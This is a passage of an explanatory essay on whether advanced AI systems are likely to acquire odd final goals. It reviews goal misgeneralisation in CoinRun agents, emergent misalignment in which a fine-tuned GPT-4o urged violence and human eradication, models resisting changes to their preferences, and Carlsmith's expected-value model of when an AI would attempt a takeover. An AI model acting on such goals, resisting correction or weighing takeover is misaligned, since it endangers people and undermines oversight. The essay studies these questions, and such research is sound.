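One commenter also objected that selection isn't always the main influence on a mind's final goals, especially over short periods or when something powerful interferes with it. Developers interfere constantly, because they choose which systems to train, copy and delete. Similarly, pugs are common because people like them, even though they wouldn't survive long among wolves.

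Commenters also disagreed about whether new knowledge changes goals. Physics students don't usually lose their taste in art when they learn quantum mechanics, but people who stop believing in God may come to want very different things. A goal seems to be at risk mainly when it depends on a belief that the new knowledge undermines, so learning quantum mechanics probably wouldn't change an AI's goal of making paperclips.

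Ants are a difficult case for the view that competition rewards intelligence, because they do extremely well with very little of it. One commenter suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and would lose if they were.

The author thinks the strongest objection is that one machine might win early and then prevent further competition. The author answers that the winner would still have to think hard to stay in control, because it would need to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. But a paperclip maximiser has good reason to do that thinking, since losing control would mean fewer paperclips.

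The argument doesn't imply that a superintelligence would be humane, and the author says that a real one might not care whether people survive. Many people would also find it pointless to become ever more intelligent with no further purpose. So even if the argument works, a superintelligence may still have an odd goal, just a different one.

### Whether any reward will do

Nobody has observed superintelligent machines competing, but developers already shape AI systems with rewards. Dung points out that developers using reinforcement learning can choose almost any reward function, which is a rule that awards points for what a system does, and train a system to be excellent at earning those points. The rule can reward silly behavior. Some game-playing programs learned to move in circles forever because this earned points, though it had nothing to do with playing the game properly.

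One limit is that the reward can't be too rare. Rewarding a program only for finishing Minecraft, a long game of exploring and building, will probably fail, because a beginner never gets that far by accident. Rewarding it for exploring and gathering materials along the way works much better.

Dung therefore leaves open whether developers could give a machine the broad abilities of a superintelligence by training it on any reward they chose. Perhaps a machine that earned rewards only for making paperclips would never learn law or chemistry. If so, a superintelligence would have to learn from other rewards, which would somewhat limit its likely goals. But the limit might be loose, because rewards for passing exams, fixing software and winning negotiations could teach a wide range of skills, and a machine could earn all of them without caring about anyone.

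This reasoning treats the reward function as the system's final goal. But a system can earn reward for months while learning to pursue something else that happens to correlate with the reward.

### Agents that kept their skill and missed the point

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

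They call this goal misgeneralisation, and define it by comparing two explanations of what the agent does. Let τ be the path it takes through the game. One explanation is that it is pursuing some goal, and the other is that it is following an arbitrary rule with no goal behind it. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little reward in the new setting but, on average,

p(τ, if pursuing a goal) > p(τ, if following an arbitrary rule)

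An agent that fell into the first pit would also earn little reward, but nobody would need a goal to explain it.

In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though it had no use for the spare keys. It had learned to pursue keys as an end in themselves.

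An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate can overstate how well it has learned to pursue the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, a baseline agent got the coin 55.5 per cent of the time, and an agent with the standard training did only 3.63 percentage points better. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the second agent avoiding monsters and not getting stuck.

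The problem was easy to reduce. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin much more reliably when they placed it randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to get them anywhere.

But these researchers knew which two goals the agent might confuse. Suppose people want a chatbot to give true answers, and they reward the answers that look true to them. True answers and convincing answers nearly always go together, and when they don't, the people giving the rewards can't tell. So they can't set up a test that separates the two goals, as the researchers could by moving the coin.

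Making a system more capable doesn't necessarily correct odd goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of the world but has a faulty idea of what is valuable. A better model of the world would make the agent less likely to blunder, but also better at pursuing the wrong goal.

These were small agents in simple games, and "run to the right" is barely a motive. Still, they remained skilled in new levels while pursuing an unintended goal, so a correct reward and a competent agent aren't enough to ensure the intended goal. This partly supports the claim that capable AI systems are likely to have odd goals, but we can't infer from these experiments how often the same thing happens in systems trained on billions of pages about what people want.

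### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect in language models. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained it further, using only examples of insecure computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when people then asked the model about other things, it told them to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

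Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 sets of examples known to have this effect. They tested the results with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They left out items on the same subject as the training, since a model that learns to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it. They measured the change in conduct as

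Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the share of bad answers before the training and r′ is the share afterwards. If a model goes from 20 per cent to 60 per cent, Δ is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, so the training has taken it halfway from where it started to behaving badly every time.

The table shows six of the models, with results averaged over the 13 sets. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Ability is the average score on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

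| Model | Change in conduct (Δ) | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 points |

Several models behaved much worse while scoring about as well as before, which is what the orthogonality thesis would suggest. The separation between behavior and capability wasn't perfect, because most of the models also gave more answers that made little sense. Larger models weren't clearly more or less susceptible. The last model in the table hardly changed, but it may not have firmer values than the others. The researchers suspect that their training method reached less of the model's unusual internal structure.

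Researchers disagree about why training a model on insecure code can make it praise violence. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared the activity inside models before and after such training. They found patterns that correspond to types of character, and one of these, a "toxic persona", most strongly controlled the effect. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, strengthened individual patterns in well-behaved models and got misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these patterns, they found stories about villains and domination. On this account, a model trained to write insecure code learns to play the kind of character who would write it.

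Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject this explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Before the harmful training, they measured how far each test prompt was from the harmful examples in the model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more evil the answer tended to be after training. Over 12 combinations of model and training data, the average correlation between a prompt's distance and how evil the answer was came to −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. They also rewrote harmful advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, and the effect fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. It's hard to see why the format would matter so much if the model had simply become a villain.

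The effect may also be easier to produce and remove than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with just a few hundred harmless examples. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) attributes a similar quick recovery largely to differences in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could shift models back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

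These results cast doubt on the idea that developers know what they are teaching a model, since training it on shoddy code could change how it talks about violence. On the other hand, the model then behaves like a stereotypical fictional villain, which fits the view of Barnett and colleagues that AI systems go wrong in human ways. Giving villainous answers often is also different from having a settled final goal. A character that weakens when someone changes the format would be poorly suited to carrying out a plan over years.

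### Whether preferences become more consistent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for settled preferences directly. They drew up a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, in case a model tended to pick whichever came first. They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices:

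P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

Here μ is the average utility of an outcome to the model, σ² is how much that utility varies between occasions, and Φ turns the fraction into a probability using the bell curve. If x has a μ of 1, y has a μ of 0, and each has a σ² of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer preference cycles like the café customer's with tea, coffee and juice. A model that answered at random would have a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, while the largest models had one in less than 1 per cent. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

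Some of the preferences were unpleasant. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were also more opposed to having their preferences changed, which is some evidence that goal stability can develop without anyone intending it. More reassuringly, larger models tended to be more averse to gaining power by force.

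The consistency is good evidence that these answers aren't random, but goals can be consistent whether they are simple or complex, humane or odd. More importantly, different models' preferences became more alike as the models grew. The researchers suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, we should expect future models to have values that people would recognise from human writing, though not necessarily ones that anyone would have chosen for them.

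These were also stated preferences about short descriptions, and they may not match behavior. For example, a man may consistently say that he would rather read Proust than watch television but still choose television when he has the chance to do either.

### Whether failures become more erratic

A machine with an odd goal should go wrong in a consistent way, while a muddled one should go wrong differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided their errors into two parts:

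error = bias² + variance

A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, and a clock whose hands jump about has variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its errors that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions. On the hardest questions, they were about as erratic as smaller models or more so, though this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, they trained models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, they improved faster at aiming for the right point than at moving steadily towards it.

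Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be a reason to doubt the likelihood claim, but their measure, error-incoherence, is easy to misread. It is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while variance falls. Suppose one model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, so its error-incoherence is 25 per cent. A better model has a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06. Its error-incoherence is 60 per cent, even though its variance is 40 per cent lower and its total error is three quarters lower.

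The tasks also had clear right answers, and the researchers don't think the models' training had taught them to aim at the wrong ones. If developers did train a system towards the wrong objective, the researchers would expect the resulting bias to dominate as the system improves and its other errors shrink. The CoinRun agent is a simple case of consistent failure, since it ran past the coin in level after level.

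These results don't conflict with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because a model can have steady preferences and still make erratic mistakes on hard tasks. Such mistakes can also be corrected. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, though an agent acting in the world often can't undo a step and try again. They studied models from 2025, and the growing length of the tasks that AI agents can finish suggests that later models stay on course for longer.

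### How far good training carries over

If bad behaviour learned from code can spread to conversation, good behaviour might spread too. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older versions of Anthropic's Claude in *Teaching Claude Why*. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Models also improved when trained on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test but not in separate audits.

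Jack Lindsey was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026. Lindsey says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both could be right, because some lessons carry over and others don't. It would help a great deal to know in advance which will. Even apparently decent motives can have effects that developers don't want. OpenAI reported in November 2026, for example, that one of its models did worse at work it had ethical doubts about.

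### Whether somewhat alien motives could be safe

Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange motives and think that this would be fatal. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Present methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives that happened to earn rewards in training.
2. What a system like this wants most is a world that people would find almost worthless.
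3. A superintelligent version could take over the world and get what it wants most.
4. So if people build a superintelligence with these methods, it will take over and create a world that people would find almost worthless.

Yudkowsky and Soares often support the first step by comparing training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith answers that evolution couldn't have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, because they had no concept of genes. Language models learn early what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, so training can build on those ideas. Barnett and colleagues add that evolution could act only on the genome, which contains nothing of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent adjusts the whole network directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison,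 since a child who grows up where everyone thinks it wrong to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

CoinRun shows that adjusting the whole network doesn't guarantee the right goal. But that agent started with no idea what a coin was or what its makers wanted, so Carlsmith's point about ideas may matter more than the one about evolution.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a language model's friendliness is very weak evidence about its motives, since developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. Carlsmith argues, more fairly, that people who treat bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence should treat good behaviour as evidence too. But I may trust a coworker's cookies partly because I know a lot about people, and we know much less about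 AI systems. Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when a system would have gained nothing by behaving badly.

Carlsmith mainly disagrees about what follows if the motives *are* strange. Developers need a system that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, not one whose long-term goals they would be happy to see it pursue without limit. An honest person deciding what to say asks whether a statement is a lie, not which answer will lead to the fewest lies over their lifetime. A machine could refuse to go rogue in a similar way, for reasons no human would share, as long as it refused in the situations it actually met. Many image classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make.

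Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that wanting more isn't enough to make a takeover worth attempting. The system may also dislike going rogue, and fear the consequences of failure. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 10 to it, a failed one costs it 50, and it dislikes trying at all by 5. If it expects to succeed with probability p, the value of trying is

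10p − 50(1 − p) − 5

At a 90 per cent chance of success, this comes to −1, so the system doesn't go rogue. At 99.9 per cent it comes to 4.94, so it does. If the system disliked going rogue by 20 instead of 5, it wouldn't do so in either case. Tarsney reaches a related conclusion about power in general, that instrumental convergence is more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power than about others.

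Carlsmith's argument therefore works best for systems of intermediate ability, which he most wants to make safe because they could help with research on controlling their successors. If a superintelligence could hardly fail at going rogue, whether it did so would depend almost entirely on how strongly it disliked the idea.

That dislike would also conflict with other motives. Companies will want AI systems that make money over several years without breaking the law. A very capable system with both motives may look for the most profitable plan that its scruples don't quite rule out. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, and adds that the stranger a system's motives are, the harder it is for people to predict how they will apply in a new situation. He finds it quite plausible that the motives will be strange. So he accepts much of the claim that odd goals are likely, and mainly disputes whether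 they would lead to catastrophe.

### Which results would move each side

The best evidence for odd goals comes from CoinRun and emergent misalignment, where training produced behaviour that nobody had asked for. The exchange rates between lives in *Utility Engineering* also support this view. The evidence for familiar goals is that a little variety in training largely fixed the problem in CoinRun, misaligned models mostly act like human villains, and larger models increasingly share preferences that probably come from human writing. Hägele and colleagues' results are evidence against any stable goal, odd or familiar, but only for tasks where the training aimed at the right thing.

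Further experiments could separate these views better:

| Experiment | Would make odd goals seem more likely | Would make them seem less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a model's goals while it learns and becomes more capable | It keeps a trivial goal from its training | The goal broadens into something people recognise |
| Give agents real chances to misbehave during long tasks | They work towards something nobody can see the point of | They behave well, or misbehave for familiar reasons |
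| Teach a model values in one setting and test it in very different ones | The lesson works only in similar settings | The lesson carries over reliably |
| Repeat the study of errors where the training objective is slightly wrong | Better models pursue the wrong objective more consistently | Their failures stay erratic |

The first experiment would also test the selection argument. That essay lists the experiment as a reason to reconsider, along with any evidence that agents with rigid, narrow goals regularly beat agents that try to become more intelligent.

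The second would matter most to the dispute between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith writes that we have not yet seen an especially worrying case of an AI system going rogue in pursuit of a goal that seems truly alien. In the cases he reviews, the systems mostly wanted to finish a task, to be helpful or harmless, or perhaps to survive. A single well-documented case of an agent that spent weeks secretly working towards something like paperclips would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares. If agents have many opportunities to do this over several years and none does, that would favour Carlsmith, though it would be weaker evidence about machines clever enough to know when they could avoid being caught.
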